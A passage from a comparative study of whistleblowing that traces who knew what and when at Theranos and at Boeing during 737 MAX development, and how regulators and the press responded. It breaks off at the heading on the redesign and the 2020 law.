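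Laboratories also have to pass an outside check called proficiency testing. Several times a year, an accredited organisation sends them samples to test without telling them the right answers. A laboratory passes if its results are close to the average for comparable laboratories. Federal rules require staff to treat these samples exactly as they treat patients' blood, because otherwise a laboratory could use its best equipment for the check and worse equipment for patients.

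### Doubts before the launch

Some people doubted the technology long before Theranos had its first customer. Ian Gibbons, a British biochemist whom Holmes hired in 2005, worked on it for years. His wife told Carreyrou that he had said "nothing was working". Gibbons died by suicide in May 2013, a few months before the launch. Theranos denied that its technology was failing. His widow's account is second-hand and has no exact date, so it shows only that a senior scientist may have known well before 2013 that the technology did not work.

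Some outsiders also had doubts about Theranos. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had answered Pfizer's technical questions evasively, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had nevertheless put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about her device. She told Walgreens that the reports were independent validation. Walgreens executives had their own doubts and never got to inspect the laboratory, but they feared losing the deal to a competitor, according to MedCity News' *Theranos Doomsday Clock*.

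The evidence is much firmer from the start of patient testing. Mark Pandori, a director of the Theranos laboratory from December 2013 to May 2014, testified that quality control was a problem throughout his time there, and compared getting an accurate result from the Edison on some tests to "flipping a coin", as Dark Daily reported. Two former employees said that in 2013 a laboratory worker reported signs that an Edison was inaccurate, and a colleague from research and development then deleted the data, according to Business Insider's *Bombshell report alleges Theranos deleted data*. Their account remains an allegation, but together with the sworn testimony it makes late 2013 a reasonable knowledge date for the breach that affected patients. Prosecutors dated the conspiracy against investors from 2010.

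### Shultz's two complaints

In early 2014, laboratory staff split some of their proficiency-testing samples and ran one half on the Edison and the other on commercial machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer, which Theranos was then routinely testing for in patients on the Edison. Senior staff showed both sets of results to Balwani, and one asked which they should report. Balwani replied that he was "extremely irritated" by people without legal training interpreting the rules, and that nobody should have run the samples on Edisons. According to former employees, he ordered staff to report only the results from the commercial machines.

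Theranos later argued that its technology was unique, so it had no peer group for comparison, and that preservatives in the samples could throw off its results. Both points may be true, and they might justify a different way of checking the Edison, but they don't justify reporting results from another manufacturer's machines as a measure of the laboratory's own accuracy.

Carreyrou reported that an employee using the alias "Colin Ramirez" described the practice to New York's public-health laboratory in March 2014. The employee was Shultz, who wrote to New York because its officials ran a proficiency-testing programme that Theranos took part in, according to Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016). Stephanie Shulman, who directed the state's evaluation of clinical laboratories, replied that the practice would violate state and federal requirements and sounded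 like "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating". She referred him to the state's investigators.

On 11 April 2014, after eight months at the company, Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality-control checks. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who disparaged Shultz's mathematics, his knowledge of laboratory science and his relationship with his grandfather, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). His grandfather, George Shultz, was a former U.S. secretary of state and a director of Theranos. Tyler Shultz resigned the next day.

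Accounts differ on the order of these events. KQED reports that Shultz complained to Holmes first and to New York afterwards, and Dark Daily mentions the alias only after his resignation. Carreyrou's dates are the best evidence because he had a copy of Shulman's reply, and New York's health department separately confirmed that it received a formal complaint in April 2014. The simplest explanation is that Shultz asked New York in March whether the practice was legal, emailed Holmes on 11 April, and made the formal complaint that same month. KQED's order may still be partly right, since Shultz seems to have raised the discarded results with Holmes before he emailed her, and she had sent him to the vice-president. Shultz therefore went outside the company in March 2014, a few weeks before the best-known internal warning.

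Tyler Shultz also warned his grandfather, George Shultz, who was an insider too, as a Theranos director. George Shultz had the standing to question Holmes and a trusted source in the laboratory, but Tyler told CBS News that his grandfather did not believe him until near the end of his life. In June 2014, two months after the warning, Theranos raised more money at a valuation of $9 billion.

On these dates, if Pandori's arrival in December 2013 marks the knowledge date, time to disclosure was only about three months. Lead over harm was still negative, at minus four to six months, because patients had been getting results since autumn 2013.

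### What the regulators did

New York had little power over Theranos, whose centres were in Arizona, California and Pennsylvania, so it forwarded the formal complaint to CMS. There is no sign that CMS acted on it before the autumn of 2015.

CMS had inspected a Theranos laboratory before the company raised its money in 2014. The *Journal* later found that the inspectors had looked only at tests run on standard equipment, not at the company's own device. A laboratory could therefore pass if its commercial machines were in order. The complaint from New York would have pointed CMS to the four tests for which the two kinds of machine gave different results.

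About a dozen doctors and nurses complained to Theranos about test results between late 2013 and late 2014, but Arizona's attorney general and health department told the *Journal* that they had received no complaints. In July 2015, more than a year after New York had forwarded the complaint, the FDA cleared Theranos's herpes test and then gave the company a waiver to run that technology outside a laboratory.

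### Cheung, Rosendorff and the newspaper

Cheung took her objections to senior managers, who told her nothing was wrong. According to The Tech Worker Handbook, they also instructed her to delete certain data points, and the sheets where she recorded failed controls kept disappearing. She resigned after seven months. She had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and for a long time she wondered whether her worries were unfounded.

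Adam Rosendorff had more authority than either of them. As laboratory director he was responsible for the quality of the results, and he testified that he lost confidence in the Edison and in several of the tests Theranos sold. He also said that managers were unwilling to do proper proficiency testing and that he felt pressured to explain away bad results when doctors complained. He resigned in late 2014. His reasons could have warned outsiders, but they did not learn them until he spoke to Carreyrou.

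Carreyrou said he could not have written the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung. Dark Daily noted that he called Shultz and Cheung "corroborating sources", which suggests that Rosendorff's account was the starting point. Shultz began talking to Carreyrou in confidence in early 2015. Carreyrou then approached Cheung, who had not planned to go to the press. The three had worked in different positions and could confirm each other's accounts, which could also be checked against internal emails. Theranos asked some patients and doctors to sign statements that the *Journal* had misrepresented them, and two signed.

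The investigation took most of 2015. Holmes declined interviews for more than five months, while the company deleted from its website the claim that many of its tests needed only a few drops of blood. Its general counsel said the change was for "marketing accuracy".

### Threats against former staff

In 2007 Theranos sued three former employees, alleging that they had misappropriated trade secrets. After Shultz complained to New York regulators, the company accused him of leaking secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement. It sent lawyers to press him for the names of other whistleblowers and, he said, hired private investigators to follow him. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Gibbons's widow, who owned Theranos shares, received a letter threatening to sue her if she kept making what the company called false statements about Holmes.

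Cheung also received a threatening letter and took it to a lawyer, who advised her to report what she had seen to the federal regulator. In September 2015 a former laboratory employee complained to CMS that the machines had major problems with stability, precision and accuracy. The *Journal* did not name this person at the time, but the date and content of the complaint fit Cheung's account. According to Entrepreneur, the employee also alleged that managers had told staff to keep using the company's technology in 2013 and 2014 although it gave "radically different results" within a single day.

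She might never have written to CMS without the threat, since she said she had expected to remain an anonymous source for a newspaper. She testified that Theranos had gone so far to cover up what was happening in its laboratory that she felt people had to see it, despite the risk.

### From the article to the "immediate jeopardy" letter

The *Journal* published its report on 15 October 2015. Holmes said on television the same day that this was what happened when you worked to change things. She said the company had sent the paper more than 1,000 pages of documents showing that the paper's statements were false. The next day Theranos stopped collecting blood in nanotainers for all but one of its tests, because the FDA regarded them as an unapproved medical device. Nine days after the article, Walgreens announced that it would open no more Theranos centres until it had answers (Primack, 2015,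 *The Theranos mess*).

CMS also inspected the California laboratory without warning that autumn. The Tech Worker Handbook credits Cheung's complaint with prompting the investigation. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", the agency's term for failings so serious that a laboratory must correct them at once. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reported that CMS inspectors found Theranos had kept testing patients despite erratic quality-control results.

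Theranos pointed out in a statement that CMS had made no finding on several of the press allegations, including that the company cheated on proficiency tests. The absence of a finding did not clear the company, and Pandori later testified that the laboratory ran patients' samples on its own machines but ran its proficiency tests on other companies'.

| Who received the warning | Date | What they did | Time to a public result |
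|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and Balwani | 11 April 2014 | Rejected it | None |
| New York State | March and April 2014 | Called the practice a violation, forwarded the complaint to CMS | None |
| CMS, from New York | About April 2014 | Nothing visible | About 21 months |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Early 2015 | Investigated and published | About 9 months |
| CMS, from a former employee | September 2015 | Inspected the laboratory | About 4 months |

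CMS published its conclusion about 21 months after it received the information from New York, and about four months after it heard from a former employee. The allegations overlapped a good deal, so the quality of the evidence is unlikely to explain the whole difference. By September 2015 CMS had a second complaint, from someone who had run the machines, and a national newspaper was asking questions. The newspaper's article in October then made it much harder for CMS to drop the matter. The article appeared about 19 months after Shultz's first message, compared with 30 days at Volkswagen.

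### Whether outsiders could have found out

Anyone could check a Theranos test by buying one for a few dollars, much as the West Virginia researchers checked a Volkswagen by renting one. Before deciding whether to invest, Google's venture-capital arm sent a member of its staff to a Walgreens to take a test, and concluded that "things may not be what they seem here", as its head told Business Insider. He said so publicly only after the *Journal* had published.

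Some doctors also compared results. In August 2014, a Phoenix doctor's patient had a near-critical potassium level at Theranos and a normal one at another laboratory three days later. But each doctor saw only a few such cases, and Theranos could attribute any one of them to ordinary variation between laboratories. The first peer-reviewed comparison in MedCity News's timeline appeared in March 2016 and found the company's cholesterol tests significantly less accurate than those of two competitors.

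Outsiders would probably have exposed Theranos eventually, but they could not find out that the company was discarding outliers and running its proficiency tests on other machines. Only insiders knew this, and these facts turned a handful of strange results into evidence of a systematic problem.

### Sanctions and refunds

In March 2016 Holmes hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond to CMS. Das and his staff reviewed the Edison's quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded there was "a possible patient impact for every test" the laboratory had reported from the device. He testified that he told Holmes the machines seemed not to have worked from the beginning, and that she blamed the laboratory's procedures. In May the company told CMS that it had voided two years of Edison results.

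Walgreens ended its contract in June 2016. In July CMS moved to cancel the California laboratory's certificate and to bar Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its laboratories and its consumer testing business in October 2016, and the company shut down in 2018.

The best count of the people affected comes from Arizona's attorney general, who reached a consumer-fraud settlement in 2017 under which Theranos paid $4.65 million in refunds. About 176,000 people in Arizona bought about 1.5 million tests between 2013 and 2016. Because one test can measure many things, these produced about 7.8 million individual results, and the company eventually voided or corrected about a tenth of them. The totals include some months after the *Journal*'s report and leave out customers in California, where the company had only two centres. Theranos's own lawyers claimed in 2015 that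 it had tested "millions of patients", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Nobody has established how many people were harmed. At the trials, one woman described a positive HIV test from Theranos that two later tests contradicted, and another described wrong results about her pregnancy. An Arizona man alleged in a lawsuit that an inaccurate result led to medical decisions that caused his heart attack. Theranos voided every Edison result because it could no longer tell which ones were right, so a voided result was not necessarily wrong.

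### The convictions, and Holmes's case in 2026

In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them, but acquitted her on the patient counts. Shultz told CNBC that the acquittal was his one disappointment with the verdict, because he had taken a risk to protect patients and not "Betsy DeVos' $100 million investment". In a separate trial, a jury found Balwani guilty on every count, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million to investors, Safeway and Walgreens, none of it for patients.

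The appeals court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions in February 2025 and refused Holmes a rehearing later that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Final Effort to Redo Criminal Appeal Is Denied*. In December it issued an amended opinion, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025), which again left the convictions in place. Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the court's docket for *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists him as the only petitioner. The court declined, Field (2026) reported on 6 October in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

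Holmes has asked President Trump to commute her sentence. She would still owe the restitution if he agreed, according to Voreacos (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*. She also asked her trial judge to cut more than two years from her sentence, and in March 2026 she received a one-year reduction. Her release date is now February 2030, and the Justice Department still listed the clemency request as pending in September, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*. Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, reported that she is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027.

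### What a prompt response in 2014 would have prevented

In its later inspection, CMS took about four months from the September 2015 complaint to declare immediate jeopardy, which gives some idea of how fast it could work. At that pace, the April 2014 complaint would have led to the same declaration in August 2014, when Theranos had been selling tests to the public for about ten months. Instead, sales continued for another 14 months before the *Journal* exposed the company, and Walgreens kept its centres open for eight months after that. About two-thirds of the selling period therefore came after CMS could have acted.

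The share of tests was probably higher than two-thirds, because Theranos was still opening centres in 2014. If the voided and corrected results were spread in the same way, a prompt response would have prevented about half a million of them. This rough estimate assumes that Walgreens would have reacted as it did in January 2016, when it stopped sending customers' blood to the California laboratory within days of the letter.

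An inspection in 2014 would have had a better chance than the earlier one, which failed, because the inspectors would have known which tests to examine and several of the people who understood the problem were still on the staff. It might still have failed, but CMS could have asked at any time for the quality-control records from early 2014, which were among those that Das later used to condemn the device.

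Investors would have gained less than patients. The investments behind Holmes's three wire-fraud convictions date from 2014, and the company's largest round closed around June of that year, so a letter in August would have come too late to protect much of the money. CMS would have had to act on the complaint within about two months to protect those investors. Patients could have benefited from a much slower response, because their losses grew with every month of testing.

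## Boeing 737 MAX: what employees knew before the two crashes

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, two months after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it, and two of the planes crashed within the next 22 months. By then Boeing employees had documented most of the relevant weaknesses in a simulator result, a fault report and emails between engineers. As far as the published record shows, none of them told anyone outside the company about the flight-control software before the first crash, on 29 October 2018. Several of them had jobs that required them to represent the FAA.

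Much of the evidence comes from the inquiry by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose staff received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. Republicans on the committee called the resulting report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff also read the engineers' emails knowing about the crashes, which can make an ordinary question look like a prediction.

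### MCAS and its single sensor

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a plane from scratch, so it put larger engines on the 737, a design from 1967 that sits low on the ground. The previous generation's engines cleared the runway by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher.

This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher still, and a wing at too steep an angle stalls and loses lift. The plane also had a problem in a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test. The control column should resist the pilot's pull smoothly throughout the turn, but on the MAX the resistance slackened.

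Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated automatically and could do so again after the pilots corrected for it. They could disable it with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

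Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software would keep pushing down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cited CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

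Boeing used a single sensor because its hazard assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation below the level that required a backup. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should not cause a catastrophic failure, so a system that can destroy the plane needs a backup. Boeing assumed that pilots would take the activation for a runaway stabiliser, a fault with a known remedy, and would react in about four seconds.

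Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, for the KC-46, an air force refuelling tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could override it just by pulling back on the stick.

### How MCAS gained authority

The first version of MCAS for the MAX was also weak. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only at higher speeds, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. A broken angle-of-attack sensor could not produce a high G-force, so the G-force requirement gave some protection against a false reading.

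Early in 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could activate without a high G-force. They also let it move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees at a time, more than four times the original limit. Planes fly slowly just after take-off, when they have little height to recover. Two programme leaders, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved the change on 30 March 2016.

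Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff in 2020 that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot had reacted far too slowly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

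### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Under a contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price by at least $1 million a plane if the FAA had required simulator sessions. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so Boeing risked losing between $200 million and almost $400 million on this one customer.

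In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted in their minutes that presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system. An authorised representative, one of the Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, approved the plan. The FAA relied heavily on these representatives, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

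A few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the wider version of MCAS, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA to ask whether the company could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it thought would take about two hours. Airline pilots therefore began flying the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. Indonesian investigators later concluded that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim.

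Boeing has denied hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had described MCAS to regulators by name, and as a new system, over many years. It also said that it had told the FAA about the extension to low speeds and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version operate on test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS altogether. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the information had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to see what the system could do. FAA officials responsible for pilot training learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

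The FAA's draft review of February 2019 found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of its regulations. An employee who wanted to report the design of MCAS in 2016 would therefore have struggled to name a rule Boeing had broken.

### The ten-second test

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about a flight simulator experiment. MCAS had activated when it should not have, and the pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", because by the time he responded he could not stop the plane from going too fast.

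From July 2015 to June 2018, Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of an internal MCAS requirements document. The document gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and described the ten-second case as slow. Boeing acknowledged that it had no record of sharing these versions with the FAA and said it was not obliged to. The committee found that at least four authorised representatives had known of the result, and it found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

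One slow reaction does not show how often pilots would be slow, but the safety of the design depended on the slowest crews. If 99 crews in 100 respond in time, each sensor failure still has a 1% chance of killing everyone on board, however quick the average reaction is. The test also took place more than three years before Boeing expanded MCAS, so it was a warning about the weaker version. A pilot in a simulator probably expects trouble, whereas the Lion Air crew faced several other alarms and did not know the system existed.

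The authorised representatives had a better channel to the regulator than any employee of Volkswagen or Theranos, but they still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the committee.

### Engineers' questions

In December 2015 an engineer and authorised representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the software made some kind of check. Boeing delivered the plane without a check that would have prevented the crashes.

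On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying slowly noticed that MCAS was undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor saw in the flight data that the repeated activations were making the plane oscillate, and recommended a formal problem report. Two days later, one engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and another replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

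A different engineer asked on 16 June whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept struggling against MCAS might eventually be left with "a large mistrim", meaning that the stabiliser would end up far out of position, as later happened in both crashes. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to handle a false sensor reading, because other systems would also react to the fault and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. They settled on a minor change to the trigger and no further test flights.

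These emails show that, more than two years before the crashes, Boeing's engineers had thought of the failure that caused them, but not that anyone expected a crash. The engineers asked sensible questions and got confident answers. Neither Boeing nor the committee has identified anyone who knew at the time about the single sensor, the repeated activations and the ten-second test, and who connected them. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, knew what their software was for. A Boeing engineer might have taken a concern to the FAA in 2016, but would have had little basis for accusing the company of wrongdoing.

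### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to have an alert that told the crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's software supplier had linked this alert to a separate display that airlines could buy as an option, so it worked only on planes that had the display and was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the fault when it tested the software in July 2015 and discovered it in August 2017, after airlines had begun flying the plane.

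Boeing decided to postpone repairing the alert until 2020, when it planned to launch a larger model, and an authorised representative agreed. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, a year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the crash that October, the company had knowingly delivered about 200 planes without a working alert.

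Boeing's delivery of planes without a working alert is the clearest breach in the case. The FAA's acting head told the committee in 2019 that safety rules had not required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to deliver every plane with a working one. The FAA and the airlines learned of the defect only after the Lion Air crash, more than 14 months after Boeing did.

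The sensor-disagreement alert might have prevented the first crash, although it would not have stopped MCAS. On the day before the accident, the same plane flew to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. MCAS pushed the nose down, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the cut-out switches. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches. If the alert had appeared, he would probably have reported it too, and mechanics might have found the cause overnight.

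### The Forkner messages

Forkner's job was to make sure the simulators behaved like the plane and to recommend to the FAA what pilots needed to learn. He flew only simulators and was neither an engineer nor a test pilot, although many news reports called him a test pilot. In November 2016 he told his deputy, Patrik Gustavsson, by instant message that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim on me", according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Pilot Assured FAA 737 Was Safe After Scary Simulator Trip*. He concluded, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", as quoted in paNOW's *Messages from former Boeing test pilot reveal Max concerns* (2019).

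Prosecutors took this to mean that Forkner had just discovered that MCAS could activate at low speed, realised he had given the FAA false information, and chosen not to correct it. He later wrote to an FAA official that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope", Bloomberg reported. In October 2021 a grand jury charged him with deceiving the FAA group that decides on pilot training, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

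The other reading is that Forkner was complaining about a faulty simulator. As soon as the messages came out, a former Boeing test pilot who knew the simulator said Forkner seemed to be struggling with several of its software problems, which may have influenced his conclusions about MCAS (Johnson, 2019, *Boeing 737 MAX test pilot grappled with simulator flaws, too*). Boeing said much the same in a statement, and added that it had briefed regulators on the changes to MCAS several times (Creedy, 2019, *Boeing says MCAS pilot messages involved simulator still under test*).

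The central question at Forkner's trial in Fort Worth in March 2022 was what he knew. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes the main witnesses' testimony. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner phoned him some time after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he confirmed it did. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that Forkner never passed this on, and said, "He lied."

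The defence pointed out that no email, text or memo recorded Loffing's call. Boeing's engineering department had also kept sending Forkner's group a document that omitted the change. The only defence witness, Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported a simulator fault at the time and that St. Germain had followed up and had it fixed. He added that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions Forkner was simulating. Forkner, who did not testify, maintained that he had learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. His lawyers also argued that the FAA had known about the change, according to their own slides, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022).

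The jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours, CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reported. The verdict means that prosecutors had not proved deliberate fraud beyond reasonable doubt, not that he never learned of the change. The missing record of the phone call is enough to explain the acquittal. The defence's account of the simulator is well supported by a fault report from the time. But MCAS did work at low speed by then, so a glitch could have led Forkner to ask the right question, and Loffing's testimony is the only account of the answer he got.

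The dispute also matters less than the publicity suggested, because Loffing and others at Boeing certainly knew about the expanded MCAS and none of them pointed out its significance to the FAA or the airlines. AviationPros reported that many aviation experts regarded Forkner as a scapegoat, and that an FAA test pilot had prepared a presentation calling the indictment "incorrect and misguided".

Forkner's other messages are harder to attribute to simulator problems. In 2017, when Lion Air officials asked for simulator training for their pilots, he pressed them to drop the request and called them "idiots" to a colleague. That December he boasted of how much money he had saved Boeing by talking airlines out of such training. He seems to have discouraged the training openly, as part of his job, and the trial never examined Boeing's instruction to keep training to a minimum.

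### Factory quality and the ethics complaint

People who raised alarms about the MAX had different concerns, though press coverage has sometimes conflated them. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, worried about how Boeing was building the planes. On 9 June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Fortune (2020) describes his concerns as overworked employees and repeated quality problems.

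Pierson got a meeting five weeks later and suggested halting production, as the military would. He later told Congress that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson wrote to the chief executive and the board after the Lion Air crash and testified in public in December 2019.

His warning was about a real danger but not the one that caused the crashes. The sensor that misled MCAS on the Lion Air flight was a second-hand part rebuilt by a Florida repair shop, so it did not come from the Renton factory. In January 2024, however, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX that Boeing had assembled at Renton, and investigators found that Boeing's workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

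Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash, and newspapers reported it that October. It concerned synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that a computer can compare with the measured speed to detect a faulty sensor. Boeing had installed such a system on its 787. The committee found emails from February 2013 showing that an engineer had proposed it for the MAX, and reported that managers had rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be certain it would have prevented the crashes.

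| Subject | First record among employees | Time before the Lion Air crash | Connection with the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reaction to MCAS | November 2012 | 6 years | Direct |
| Synthetic airspeed | February 2013 | 5 years 8 months | Might have revealed the faulty sensor |
| Reliance on one sensor | December 2015 | 2 years 10 months | Direct |
| Repeated activation | June 2016 | 2 years 4 months | Direct |
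| Inoperative disagree alert | August 2017 | 14 months | Possible contribution |
| Factory quality | June 2018 | Under 5 months | None established |

The danger was therefore on record from November 2012, but this was not yet a breach, since a manufacturer may find a weakness in a design and correct it before selling the plane. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. The admission corresponds to November 2016, which is the best knowledge date for the case. It applies to Boeing but not to Forkner, who was later acquitted. Readers who doubt that date can use August 2017, when Boeing indisputably knew it was delivering planes that did not match their certificate.

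### Between the two crashes

The second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first. By then, the FAA had much of the information that might have kept the plane from flying. On 6 and 7 November 2018, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for pilots that did not mention MCAS, although an earlier FAA draft had. Boeing named and described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked. In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had never tested in a simulator how a combination of failures leading to an unwanted MCAS activation would affect the crew.

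That month the FAA also estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Another crash within a few months may have seemed unlikely, because 15 crashes spread evenly over 30 years would be one every two years, and only a small part of the eventual fleet was flying in early 2019. But one MAX had already crashed in the first 17 months of service, which should have cast doubt on any calculation that made a crash seem so unlikely.

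In February 2019 Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department, which had opened a criminal investigation, so prosecutors had them 10 to 37 days before the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

The messages became public on 18 October 2019. *Boeing pilots' messages on 737 MAX safety raise new questions* (Shepardson, 2019) reported that Boeing's shares fell and that members of Congress called for a shake-up of its management. The FAA said it was "disappointed" that Boeing had not shown it the document as soon as the company found it (Fortune, 2019). Boeing said it had given the messages to the FAA and government investigators itself (AIN, 2019). The committee's chairman blamed the FAA as well, for withholding related emails.

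The first insiders known to have given outsiders information about the MAX's development were the whistleblowers who contacted the committee after it opened its inquiry within days of the second crash. Lead over harm was therefore negative for both crashes. This excludes Boeing's transfer of documents to prosecutors, because the company, not an individual insider, made it. If the transfer counts, time to disclosure was 27 months and time to publication was about eight months. Lead over harm was then minus three to four months for the first crash and plus one to five weeks for the second.

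### Whether earlier release could have prevented the second crash

Publishing the messages in February 2019 would have added little technical knowledge. The most striking fact in them was that MCAS had activated at low speed, and the Lion Air crash had already shown that to everyone involved. But they also suggested that Boeing had misled the FAA, which might have made a difference. When they were published in October, seven months after the plane was grounded, they caused an uproar within a day. In February, some 350 of the planes were still carrying passengers, and the public did not know that the FAA had estimated there could be 15 crashes.

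The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, but it had resisted strong reasons to act since December 2018, and for two days after the crash it maintained that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Information also did not always reach the people in charge. When the committee's staff interviewed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, in December 2019, he was unaware of the ten-second test, which a televised hearing had made public five weeks earlier, and did not know the details of his own agency's risk estimate.

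Releasing the messages would probably not have been enough on its own to keep the Ethiopian plane on the ground. Prosecutors also normally keep evidence confidential during an investigation, and to act in time they would have had to recognise within weeks that these messages bore on the safety of planes still flying. They could have shown the messages privately to the FAA, but that would have brought less pressure than publication.

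The ten-second test would have been a better disclosure. After the Lion Air crash, both Boeing and the FAA were counting on pilots to recognise the fault and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and the test was direct evidence that a professional pilot might not do so in time. An employee who sent it to the FAA and a newspaper in November 2018 would have given them almost four months before the second crash. Airlines could have put their pilots through the scenario in a simulator without waiting for the FAA to ground the plane.

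If an authorised representative had taken the test result and the emails about faulty sensors to the FAA in June 2016, the agency could have withheld approval, as regulators did with Volkswagen's 2016 models. It had not yet certified the plane and would have had almost nine months to insist on a second sensor, which Boeing had already used on the tanker. Because both crashes came later, disclosure then could have saved all 346 people.

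### The redesign and the 2020 law

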